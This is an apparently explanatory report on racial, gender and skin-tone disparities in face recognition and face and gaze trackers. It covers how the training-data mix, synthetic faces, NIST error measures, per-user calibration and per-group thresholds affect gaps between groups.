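Adding people from the group with the lowest AUC helped that group far more than adding people from other groups, and it narrowed the gap between groups. On BUPT, the group labelled African started with the lowest AUC. Adding African people reduced the widest gap, while adding Caucasian people increased it, because the networks already did best on Caucasian faces, even when the starting set had none.

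A group missing from the training data does not always have the highest error rate, and adding it can make accuracy less equal across groups. Chen and colleagues argued that collecting more data can reduce discrimination, but they meant data drawn from the whole population, which adds people from every group. Before adding people from only one group, a team has to measure which group has the highest error rate.

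On VMER, the researchers also took starting sets of different sizes, all from the group they would test, and added 200 more people either from that group or from another. The larger the starting set, the less it mattered which group the extra 200 came from. Rolf and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern, since a group's first examples reduce its error most. VMER has too few people to show whether the advantage of adding people from the tested group ever disappears.

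The results for the two smaller datasets come from few test people. Twenty people with 25 pictures each give almost 125,000 pairs to compare, but a different 20 people could have given a noticeably different AUC. Repeating the training five times, as Hong and colleagues did, doesn't remove that uncertainty, because the test people stayed the same.

### Why the largest dataset gave a different answer

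On BUPT, training on African and Caucasian pictures improved results for all four groups more than training on Asian or Indian pictures did, even for Asian and Indian faces.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues had found the same thing in the same data in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). They trained four kinds of network on 7,000 people from one group at a time and tested them on 6,000 RFW pairs from each group. The table shows the percentage of pairs that ArcFace judged correctly, where guessing would score 50.

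| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The networks recognised Asian people better after training on Caucasian or African faces than after training on Asian faces. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled much more of the picture in the training data than in the test data, which could have made those training pictures less useful.

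Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, repeated the single-group experiment with the same source of training people, the same test set and ArcFace. They cropped and aligned every face first, whereas Gwilliam and colleagues had only resized the pictures. The exception disappeared, and every group did best with its own data. On Asian faces, a network trained only on Asian people scored 89.2 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for one trained only on Caucasian people.

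The odd result on BUPT therefore probably comes from how the researchers prepared the pictures. Face size can't be the whole explanation, because the result remained after Hong and colleagues controlled for it, but misaligned faces or the training schedule could account for the rest. A tracking team that finds no benefit from a new group's recordings should first check that its software crops them the same way as the others.

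Kolla and Savadamuthu also started with a training set of 7,000 people from each of four racial groups and left out one group at a time. The table shows each group's accuracy with and without that group in the training set.

| Group left out | Accuracy with all four groups | Accuracy without this group | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.85% | 83.05% | 3.3 times |
| Asian | 94.37% | 85.60% | 2.6 times |
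| Caucasian | 96.97% | 92.08% | 2.6 times |
| Indian | 95.48% | 92.05% | 1.8 times |

The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since the groups that remained in training never lost more than 1.3 points. Leaving a group out of training hurts face recognition much more than face detection, where leaving out Black faces lowered the score of Moussi and colleagues' detector by a few points.

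Kolla and Savadamuthu suggest two reasons why recognition of African faces suffered most. First, African faces were less similar to the other groups' faces in the networks' embeddings, so training on the other groups taught the networks less about African faces. Second, the African pictures may have been valuable in training because they were of high quality. Software that rates face pictures gave them the highest scores in both the training and test sets, and gave the Asian pictures the lowest, but the researchers add that the software might be biased.

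Women make up an estimated 1.6 per cent of the African faces in the RFW test set, compared with between 26 and 32 per cent of the faces in each other group. RFW's results for African faces are therefore almost entirely results for men, for whom recognition usually works better, and may understate error rates for Black women.

### Whether equal shares are fairest

Gwilliam and colleagues tried 89 mixes of the four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. They measured unevenness as the variance, the average squared distance of the four groups' accuracies from their mean. The table shows some of the ArcFace results, in per cent.

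| Training people | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 60% African, 13.3% from each other group | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
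| All Caucasian | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

Training on a mix with 30 per cent African people gave more even accuracy across racial groups than training on an equal split, and was just as accurate on average. Training on African people alone also gave more even accuracy than the equal split, and was slightly more accurate.

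The comparison between 25 and 30 per cent probably exaggerates the benefit. Each published accuracy corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 6,000, which suggests that the researchers trained each mix only once. They tested 22 other mixes in which every group had between 23 and 30 per cent of the people, and 21 of them had a lower variance than the equal split. Six of those 21 had extra Caucasian people, the group already recognised most accurately. The equal split's variance was therefore probably high by chance, and that of the 30 per cent mix, the lowest of all these, was probably low by chance. The near-equal mixes typically had a variance of about 11.

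Larger changes in the training mix give better evidence. The variance stayed between 8.8 and 9.5 when African people made up 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the training set, but rose to 16.5, 20.4 and 40.9 when Caucasian people made up the same shares. Adding African people thus made the results somewhat more even, while adding Caucasian people made them much less even. Hong and colleagues likewise found that adding people from the worst-served group narrows the gap and adding people from the best-served group widens it.

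Even accuracy across racial groups is a poor target on its own. Of the 89 training mixes, the one with the most even accuracy had 75 per cent Asian and 25 per cent African people. It was less accurate for all four groups than the equal split, and by more than eight points for Caucasian people.

Kolla and Savadamuthu's results don't support training on African people alone. Of their single-group networks, the African-only one had the smallest spread in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points across the four groups. The network trained on all four groups had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, but the comparison is not quite fair because it also had four times as many training people. Still, African-only training left Asian accuracy at 78.8 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for the full set. Their result is the better guide for a team building a working system because they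 cropped and aligned the faces and reached much higher accuracy.

They also trained a network on MS1MV3, which has about five million pictures of 91,000 people and is 76.3 per cent Caucasian and 2.6 per cent Indian. This network was more accurate than the balanced network for every group, including Indian people (97.3 against 95.5 per cent). If the shares apply to people as well as pictures, MS1MV3 has about 2,400 Indian people, a third as many as the balanced set. Evidently, recognition can be more accurate for a group that is scarce in a large training set than for one that is well represented in a small set.

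The two networks also had nearly the same standard deviation in accuracy across groups, 1.16 points for MS1MV3 and 1.13 for the balanced set. But the MS1MV3 network made 3.7 times as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian ones, and the balanced network 1.9 times as many. Kolla and Savadamuthu warn that a more accurate network isn't less biased just because its accuracy differs less between groups. The MS1MV3 network would still be the better choice for Asian users, since it made fewer errors on Asian faces too.

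### More pictures of the same people

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures of one group to a training set of 2,500 people per group with ten pictures each. They added either five more pictures of each existing person in that group or 1,250 new people with ten pictures each. Adding pictures of existing people raised accuracy more in all but one combination of the group that gained pictures and the group tested.

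Cherepanova and colleagues found a similar pattern in their gender experiments. Expression and gaze trackers, however, improved more with new people than with new frames. A recognition network needs several photographs of a person to learn how that person's appearance varies, whereas a tracker must learn what an open jaw or a sideways glance looks like on anybody, and each new person provides another example.

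The recognition datasets contain celebrity photographs from different occasions, with new lighting, hair and poses, while neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Gwilliam and colleagues also started with 10,000 people, whereas a tracking team with nine participants has very little data on how faces vary. The recognition result therefore supports filming the team's existing participants on different days and in different places, but not filming them for longer.

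Altered copies of pictures were less useful. Blurring patches of the training faces raised accuracy slightly, but only with African or Caucasian training data, which already worked best.

### Synthetic faces

A developer who can't recruit enough people from a group might generate synthetic faces for that group instead. Privacy is another reason to use synthetic faces, because most large face datasets consist of pictures that researchers took from the web without consent. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 such datasets, ten of which their makers no longer provide. The real data are also unbalanced. In CASIA-WebFace, a standard training set of celebrity pictures, 84.5 per cent of the faces are Caucasian, according to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025).

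Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected results on RFW for networks trained on real and synthetic data. The table shows four of them, as percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.35 | 86.32 | 94.20 | 89.12 |
| VariFace (synthetic, balanced) | 93.63 | 91.80 | 95.90 | 93.32 |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | 84.15 | 85.35 | 90.28 | 87.50 |
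| WebFace-4M (real) | 97.63 | 97.10 | 98.98 | 97.72 |

Models trained on VariFace, a synthetic dataset deliberately balanced across racial groups, performed better for every group than models trained on CASIA-WebFace, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 7.9 to 4.1 points. Balance may not explain all of the improvement, because the largest version of VariFace has about 12 times as many images as CASIA-WebFace. Models trained on WebFace-4M, a real dataset that is also larger than CASIA-WebFace, did better still, with a gap of 1.9 points.

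Most other synthetic sets did worse than the real ones. Of the 12 that Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared, networks trained on ten were least accurate on African faces. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) reports a larger gap between racial groups for networks trained on synthetic faces than for one trained on real faces, on test pictures balanced for head pose, image quality and brightness.

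The likely cause is that the generators learn from unbalanced collections of real faces. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) built a generator that takes age, race and gender as settings. They asked it for equal numbers of every combination, but the people it produced for rare race and age groups looked too much like one another. Balancing the labels does not ensure equal variety, which depends on the faces the generator learned from. Removing near-duplicates and faulty images left about 15,000 of the original 28,000 invented people.

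To test recognition, a network was trained on 500,000 generated images of 10,000 people with balanced labels. Each group's false non-match rate was divided by the overall rate, at a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000, so a ratio of 1 means the group's rate equals the overall rate. Across five standard tests, the worst racial group's ratio averaged 1.10 for this network, compared with 1.53 for one trained on Vec2Face and 1.28 for one trained on HyperFace, another synthetic set.

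The balanced network was also much less accurate, averaging 76.4 per cent, against 93.5 per cent for Vec2Face and 88.4 per cent for HyperFace. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to an earlier stage of training. Low accuracy makes the ratio look better, because no group can fail more than 100 per cent of the time. If a network rejects 80 per cent of same-person pairs overall, the worst group's ratio can't exceed 1.25, but if it rejects 20 per cent, the ratio could be as high as 5. These results therefore show little about whether balanced synthetic faces produce a fairer system at an acceptable accuracy.

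Synthetic faces may suit tracking better than recognition. When software renders a face from a 3D model, the exact position of each landmark is available from the model, so nobody has to label the image. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite rendered datasets that led to state-of-the-art results in locating landmarks, at an estimated cost of $7,200 per 100,000 images. A team could render as many darker-skinned faces as it wanted, under any lighting, but it would still need real recordings to check that the tracker works on real skin.

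### Different causes for false matches and false non-matches

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit, and reports false matches and false non-matches separately for different groups. Its summary page, *FRTE Demographics*, also distinguishes the causes of the two types of error.

False matches can be more common in one group, even when every picture is excellent, if an algorithm's similarity scores for that group are shifted relative to other groups'. NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible reason for such a shift. Kolla and Savadamuthu's figures show one. Their network trained without African faces averaged 91.7 per cent across the four groups when each group had its own best threshold, but only 86.6 per cent when all groups shared one. For the network trained on all four groups, sharing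 a threshold lowered the average by only 0.3 points.

False non-matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. NIST's examples of faults are too little light on dark-skinned people, too much light on fair-skinned people, and very tall or short people photographed at an angle because nobody adjusted the camera. More training data can't correct these faults.

NIST measures false matches and false non-matches on different pictures. For false matches, it compares high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which largely removes the effect of bad photography. The threshold allows three false matches in 100,000 overall. For false non-matches, it compares portraits with medium-quality photographs taken at airport immigration desks, where the camera and lighting can affect the result.

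In 2019, NIST reported that most algorithms performed differently across groups. According to Kolla and Savadamuthu's summary, false match rates varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates varied by a factor of at most 3. West African, East African and East Asian people had the highest false match rates, and Eastern European people had the lowest. Many algorithms from Chinese developers had lower false match rates on East Asian faces than other algorithms did. This is good evidence that training data matter, though developers' methods may differ in other ways too.

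NIST has kept testing since then and last updated its summary table in March 2025. The table includes the worst-served group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all groups' rates. A few very high rates distort this mean less than an ordinary average. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* gives an example from July 2022, in which an algorithm from Corsight AI had a ratio of 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches. If a typical group had three false matches in 100,000 comparisons, the worst-served group would have about 62. The company announced the results as a sign of its leadership in reducing bias, which shows that judgments about bias can depend heavily on which type of error is considered.

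False matches can have serious consequences, particularly when police search a large gallery. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026.

Face trackers make no false matches, but the conditions that cause false non-matches also affect them. Dim light can make a recogniser reject a dark-skinned person's photograph, and it can also make a tracker lose the face, as happened with the HP webcam. A camera at the wrong height gives both systems an awkward view of the face. A small tracking study can address these problems by changing the lighting or camera position before recruiting more people.

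## What per-user calibration does to differences between groups

Per-user calibration gives a tracker some data on the person it will track. Someone whose group was missing from a nine-person training set can supply a little of the missing data in under a minute. Whether this narrows the gap between groups depends on what kind of error the worse-served group has more of.

### Constant and varying errors

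A tracker's error on one person has a part that stays the same and a part that changes from frame to frame. The constant part comes from the shape of the person's eyes, the proportions of their face and the position of the camera. A gaze tracker that locates someone's eyelids wrongly, for example, may place their gaze three degrees too low in every frame. The varying part comes from dim light, noise in the picture or a blurred eyelid. Calibration subtracts the constant part but not the varying part, which is different in the next frame.

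If the varying part averages out to zero, the two combine as follows:

error = √(constant² + varying²)

Error here means root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. The figures below, in degrees, are invented to show the formula applied to two pairs of groups, on the assumption that calibration removes the constant part completely.

| | Constant part | Varying part | Error before | Error after |
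|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, group A | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Pair 1, group B | 5 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Gap in pair 1 | | | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Pair 2, group A | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Pair 2, group B | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Gap in pair 2 | | | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Calibration lowers the error for all four groups, but it halves the gap in pair 1 and nearly doubles it in pair 2. Both groups in pair 2 start with the same constant error, which is large enough to hide most of the difference in how noisy their pictures are. Calibration removes the constant error, so the gap widens. This happens whenever two groups have equal constant errors and unequal varying errors.

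An imbalance in the training data probably adds to the constant part of the error, since a network trained on few eyes like a user's may make the same error on them every time. A camera that records too little light from dark skin adds mainly to the varying part. Calibration therefore corrects for unrepresentative training data better than for a poor image.

Noisy pictures also make the calibration itself worse. If the software estimates the constant part from n known points, and the errors at those points are independent, some of the noise ends up in the estimate:

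error after calibration = varying × √(1 + 1/n)

With nine calibration points, the errors in pair 2 are about 1.1 degrees for group A and 3.2 degrees for group B, close to the ideal. With one point, group A's error falls from 3.2 to 1.4 degrees, while group B's stays at 4.2.

### Correcting gaze with a few known points

Gaze trackers are the easiest to calibrate because the user can look at a dot whose position on the screen is known. The simplest correction subtracts one fixed offset. Baumann and Dierkes (2023), in *Neon Accuracy Test Report*, tested a wearable eye tracker made by Pupil Labs and found that an offset reduced the median error from 1.8 to 1.3 degrees. By the formula above, the constant part of the error was roughly 1.2 degrees, although the formula doesn't strictly apply to medians.

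A linear fit can also correct predictions that are too spread out or too close together. *Saliency Prediction for Mobile User Interfaces* (2017) fitted one for each session with a phone gaze tracker, reducing the average error from 3.5 to 1.4 cm. The researchers fitted it on three-quarters of the calibration frames and tested it on the rest. Neighbouring frames of the same target may have been in both sets, which would overstate the improvement to expect in use.

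Krafka and colleagues tried a more flexible correction with the tracker they trained on GazeCapture. For each of 150 test people, they fitted a regression model to the network's internal description of the face, using frames in which the person looked at up to 13 fixed dots. They then tested the model on the other dots. The table shows average error in centimetres for one network shared by all devices and for the same network trained further for each type of device.

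| Calibration points | Shared network, phones | Shared network, tablets | Gap | Device-specific, phones | Device-specific, tablets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.83 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 2.53 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 4.41 | 2.49 | 1.65 | 3.12 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 3.50 | 1.74 | 1.52 | 2.56 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 1.64 | 3.04 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| 13 | 1.56 | 2.81 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.12 | 0.78 |

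Calibration on 13 points lowered the error in every case. Tablets supplied only about 15 per cent of the frames, so tablet users were in a sense an under-represented group. With the shared network, 13 points lowered the error by 0.21 cm on phones but only 0.02 cm on tablets, which widened the gap between them. With device-specific training, the gap stayed almost the same. Calibration on four or five points widened the gap with both kinds of training.

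People also hold tablets further away than phones, so the same angular error covers more of the screen, and calibration can't change that. *GazeSwipe* (2025) tested four calibration strategies on phones and tablets and likewise found that error was about 0.5 cm higher on tablets, both before and after calibration.

Later work has tried to calibrate better with fewer points. *On Device Few Shot Personalization for Real Time Gaze Estimation* (2019) points out that Krafka and colleagues' method is inaccurate with few points, and that retraining the network's last layers instead needs a lot of calibration data and is hard to do on a phone. *WEBEYETRACK* (2025), a gaze tracker that runs in a web browser, prepares for calibration during the original training. It treats each training participant as a separate task, adjusts a copy of the network in a few steps on a handful of that person's frames,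 then changes the starting network so that such adjustments work better. The resulting network can adapt to a new person from very little data, but its training doesn't include adapting to people from groups missing from the training set.

*DiTGaze* (2025) presents another approach, in which a new user provides nine images with known gaze directions. A generator adapts to the face in 30 seconds, then produces pictures of the same person looking in other directions, which the system can add to the nine real ones for training. This works only if the generated eyes point in the labeled directions. Face generators tend to produce less variety for groups that are rare in their own training data, so somebody would need to check the labels separately for each group.

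Changes in head pose and lighting can make part of the "constant" error vary. An offset measured while someone holds a phone upright may be wrong when they lie on a sofa. *Pose-Robust Calibration Strategy for Point-of-Gaze Estimation on Mobile Phones* (2025) therefore treats the variety of head poses during calibration as a separate factor from the number of points. The toolbox in *EyeTheia* (2026) trains its network further on a small set of samples at the start of every session, which also corrects for any camera movement since the last session.

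Some recent trackers calibrate without asking the user to look at dots. *GazeAgent* (2026) describes AI glasses that calibrate from the wearer's ordinary behaviour, using a model that interprets it. Personalising that model lowered the median gaze error from 5.0 to 2.7 degrees. The system keeps an update only if it improves results on stored data from the same person, which is sensible because four-point calibration made results worse for Krafka and colleagues' tablet users.

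*GazeSwipe* tests automatic calibration too. Error varied less between participants after calibration, particularly with the automatic strategies, and one participant's error fell by more than half. Errors also became more alike across SpecTracle's nine participants after calibration. Both results fit the idea that much of the difference between people is constant, but neither study compares groups.

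### Calibrating facial movements

Researchers have looked for ways to calibrate facial movement tracking with few or no labels. The simplest uses the person's resting face as a reference. Suppose one person's eyebrows are 20 units above their eyes at rest and 26 when raised, while another's are 26 units above at rest and 32 when raised. A tracker that uses only this distance can't distinguish the second person's resting face from the first person's raised eyebrows. If it subtracts each person's resting value, both people score 0 at rest and 6 with their eyebrows raised.

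Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson, in *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection*, calibrated to each person without asking anyone to hold a neutral face. They described each frame with 1,606 numbers for the landmark positions and the pattern of edges, then subtracted each number's median over the person's video. This raised the average F1-score from 0.33 to 0.46 over 14 combinations of facial movement and dataset. For raised outer eyebrows in one dataset, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

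The method clearly helped only on those 14 combinations. On the others, the effect was smaller or negative. Classifiers trained on three datasets together and tested on the three movements that all three datasets shared averaged 0.49 with and without the subtraction.

The method's weak point is its assumption that people look neutral most of the time. In one of the three datasets they didn't, so the median was some average expression instead of a neutral one. The same would happen with a calibration clip in which a new user performs one expression after another, so a tracking team using this method should also record a few seconds of a relaxed face.

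*Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Meta that animates a photorealistic avatar from four cameras inside a virtual-reality headset. Before a call, the user makes six reference expressions, including a neutral face and a jaw opened as wide as possible. The network receives a description of these six pictures along with each new frame, so it can compare a half-open jaw with that person's fully open jaw without being retrained.

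The six calibration pictures reduced the error in face shape by about 18 per cent on 32 people the network had not seen, and further expressions added little. Bai and colleagues chose the six by how much they improved results on the test people, so the figure is probably a little high. They trained on 234 people with detailed 3D face models. When they cut that number to as few as eight, methods based on landmarks or a 3D mesh of the face were competitive with theirs, so the calibration pictures evidently didn't replace data from other people.

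Bai and colleagues say calibration pictures help because they show how the person's face moves and because they come from the same session, with the same light and headset position. But they also propose recording the pictures once and reusing them, which would provide only the first benefit. SpecTracle's calibration also helped less when the researchers tested it in another place. Bai and colleagues aimed for a system that works across the range of human diversity, but they don't report errors by skin tone or gender.

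### Evidence by skin tone and gender

No published study appears to report a gaze or blend-shape tracker's error by skin tone or gender both before and after calibration. Akgül and colleagues noted in 2026 that gaze estimation had no comprehensive benchmark of bias, and they measured gaps only in uncalibrated networks. The nearest evidence comes from studies of software that detects facial movements and software that measures heart rate from video of the face.

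In *DeepFN*, Hernandez, McDuff and colleagues (2021) tested whether removing each person's appearance makes up for training on the wrong demographic group. For each person, they used ordinary, unlabeled pictures to train a network to redraw that person's expressions on one shared face, that of the most expressive participant in the dataset. They then trained a second, small network to detect 12 facial movements from the redrawn pictures.

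The researchers always trained the second network on four people from one group, then tested it on new people from the same group or on people from the other group. They repeated each test 20 times with different people. The lighter-skinned group had Fitzpatrick types I and II, and the darker-skinned group had types V and VI. The scores below are the average of F1 and accuracy, in per cent.

| | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group | Penalty |
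|---|---|---|---|
| Skin type, original pictures | 55.2 | 49.9 | 5.3 |
| Skin type, redrawn pictures | 58.7 | 57.4 | 1.3 |
| Gender, original pictures | 55.0 | 52.6 | 2.4 |
| Gender, redrawn pictures | 60.2 | 57.7 | 2.5 |

Redrawing the faces removed three-quarters of the penalty for training on people of the other skin type. In the gender comparison, it raised scores by about five points but did not change the penalty. So even with four people in the training set, per-user calibration can compensate for some kinds of missing training data, but not all.

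The skin-type result comes from seven lighter-skinned and eight darker-skinned people. When the researchers trained and tested on lighter-skinned people, they used four of the seven for training and two for validation, leaving one for testing. The software scored higher on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people, with or without redrawing. Six of the eight darker-skinned people were women, and women in this dataset made stronger expressions, so gender may explain that difference. The method took 50,000 training steps per person, which Hernandez and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use.

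A camera can detect the very slight changes in skin colour as blood pulses through the face, though less clearly on darker skin. The heart-rate study, *MobilePhys* (2022), compares three ways of adapting a network to a person from the first 18 seconds of a recording. The training videos included nobody with type V or VI skin. The table gives the average error in beats per minute for three skin-type groups, for people sitting still in natural light.

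| Skin type | People | Ordinary further training | Prepared network, pulse from the fingertip | Prepared network, pulse estimated from the face video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 11 | 4.52 | 1.51 | 2.19 |
| III–IV | 20 | 2.69 | 1.04 | 1.91 |
| V–VI | 8 | 8.45 | 2.31 | 17.31 |

A prepared network is trained in advance to adapt quickly, as in *WEBEYETRACK*. For the fingertip method, the user holds a finger over the phone's rear camera while the front camera films the face, so the correct pulse reading hardly depends on the face video. With this method, the gap between the lightest and darkest groups was 0.8 beats per minute, compared with 3.9 for ordinary further training. When the software instead estimated the pulse from the face video, which is unreliable on darker skin, the network learned the estimate's errors and the gap was 15.1.

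*MetaPhys* (2020), which introduced the method that relies on the face video, also reports a trend towards worse results on darker skin.

The same risk applies to any tracker that produces its own calibration labels or gets them from another tracker, as SpecTracle does with an iPhone. Labels based on the positions of dots on a screen are safer if the person looks at the dots.

All three heart-rate methods used data from the person, so none of the columns shows an uncalibrated error. Five of the eight people with the darkest skin were recorded with an iPhone in winter, when the room was dimmer, compared with three of the 11 with the lightest, so the effects of skin tone and light can't be separated. The fingertip method also didn't make the signal itself more equal. The signal-to-noise ratio was 6.7 decibels worse for the darkest group than for the lightest after ordinary further training,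 and 7.5 decibels worse with the fingertip method. The fingertip method found the right heart rate in a signal that was still much noisier, which fits the idea that calibration leaves the varying part alone.

### Two companies' own figures

Companies that sell webcam eye tracking have published errors by group for calibrated or probably calibrated sessions. Across all of RealEye's sessions, the median error was 6.7 per cent of the screen's diagonal and the mean was 8.0 per cent. The White and Black groups compared earlier had the lowest and highest medians of its six groups, at 5.3 and 9.1 per cent. The Black group's median error was therefore 1.7 times the White group's, though RealEye calls the spread modest.

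RealEye's article on skin tone doesn't say whether the sessions were calibrated, but they probably were, because RealEye's comparison of its trackers says this version starts with a quick calibration on the four corners of the screen. If so, a gap of 3.8 percentage points remained after calibration. The company gives no uncalibrated errors, so outsiders can't tell whether calibration narrowed or widened the gap. Krafka and colleagues' phone-to-tablet gap was also widest with four calibration points, though RealEye's method may work better with so few.

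iMotions' *WebET 3.0 Validation Study* (2023) came to a different conclusion. The company tested its own tracker on 255 people around the world, who calibrated on 13 points at the start and end and at intervals in between. The median error was 2.08 degrees. Participants reported their own ethnicity, and the differences between six ethnic groups were not significant (p = 0.18). People with glasses had significantly larger errors.

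iMotions ran these comparisons after removing the 20 people with the largest errors, and doesn't report which groups they belonged to. If most of them came from one group, the test missed much of that group's disadvantage. The study gives no group averages either. Suppose the errors within each group had a standard deviation of one degree and each group had about 40 people. A difference of 0.45 degrees between two groups, about a fifth of the median error, could then easily have gone unnoticed. A gap as large as RealEye's, relative to the error, would probably have shown up, unless the 20 exclusions hid it or some groups were very small.

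The p-value of 0.15 for gender may be too high. The test's degrees of freedom match a comparison of three groups, but iMotions writes that it left out the only participant who was neither male nor female, which would leave two. For two groups, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

### People who never get calibrated

Calibration can't help someone whose face the software can't find, like Desi Cryer in front of the HP webcam. The calibration experiments mostly leave such people out. Krafka and colleagues used only the frames in which software had found both the face and the eyes, about 61 per cent of them. Their test set included only people who had looked at the full set of dots, so it excluded anyone who gave up partway.

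Online webcam eye-tracking studies can lose many participants. *Deep learning models for webcam eye tracking in online experiments* describes a study in which researchers had to exclude 53 of 118 online participants, for reasons that included failures to detect a face, unsteady frame rates and missing files.

Calibration failure rates can also differ between groups, and not always in the expected direction. In *The Feasibility of Using Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking in Research*, researchers calibrated eye-tracking glasses for 35 of 38 people with Alzheimer's disease but only 34 of 50 older people without it. Many of the failures involved trifocal lenses, cataracts or irregular pupils.

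Suppose calibration lowers the error from 4 to 2 degrees for everyone who completes it, but 5 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another fail to complete it. A study of calibrated users will find no gap between the groups. If the people who failed keep using the uncalibrated tracker, the groups' average errors are 2.1 and 2.4 degrees, and a fifth of the second group still has an error of 4 degrees. If they stop using it, there is no gap in average error among the remaining users.

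Some people will give up if the tracker keeps losing their face. RealEye's newer tracker can pause a session when it loses sight of the face and resume once it has detected the face steadily for about three seconds, so a person whose face it often loses would sit through many pauses. Calibration that runs in the background requires less patience, and all five participants who compared *GazeAgent*'s two calibration modes preferred the automatic one. To check whether calibration works equally well across groups, developers should report what share of each group starts it, finishes it and keeps using the tracker, alongside the errors.

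### Separate thresholds in face recognition

Face recognition operators can make an adjustment similar to gaze calibration by setting a different similarity threshold for each group. If every score in one group is 0.05 higher than in another, for both same-person and different-person pairs, raising that group's threshold by 0.05 gives both groups the same error rates. This shift behaves like the constant part of a gaze error. If one group's same-person and different-person scores overlap more, changing its threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, as it did for the women in the earlier invented example.

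In Kolla and Savadamuthu's results, separate thresholds raised the accuracy of a network trained without African faces from 86.6 to 91.7 per cent. This recovered about 60 per cent of the accuracy lost by leaving those faces out, and recovering the rest required the missing data.

The main objection is that the system has to know which group each person belongs to. Someone must ask, or software must guess from the picture, and programs such as FairFace often guess wrong. If a fifth of the women in the invented example were judged by the men's threshold, the women's false matches would rise from 9 to about 15 in 100,000. People of mixed ancestry may fit none of the categories. If people state their own group, an impostor can claim whichever one has the lowest threshold. The operator would also have to explain to two people with the same score that it accepted one and rejected the other because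 of their race.

Per-user calibration avoids this objection because it uses the person's own data and no group label. A phone that only has to recognise its owner could do something similar by comparing the owner's pictures with a stored set of strangers' faces and raising the threshold until almost none of the strangers match. It would need several pictures of the owner to check that it still unlocks for them, whereas a passport gate usually has only one picture of each traveller.
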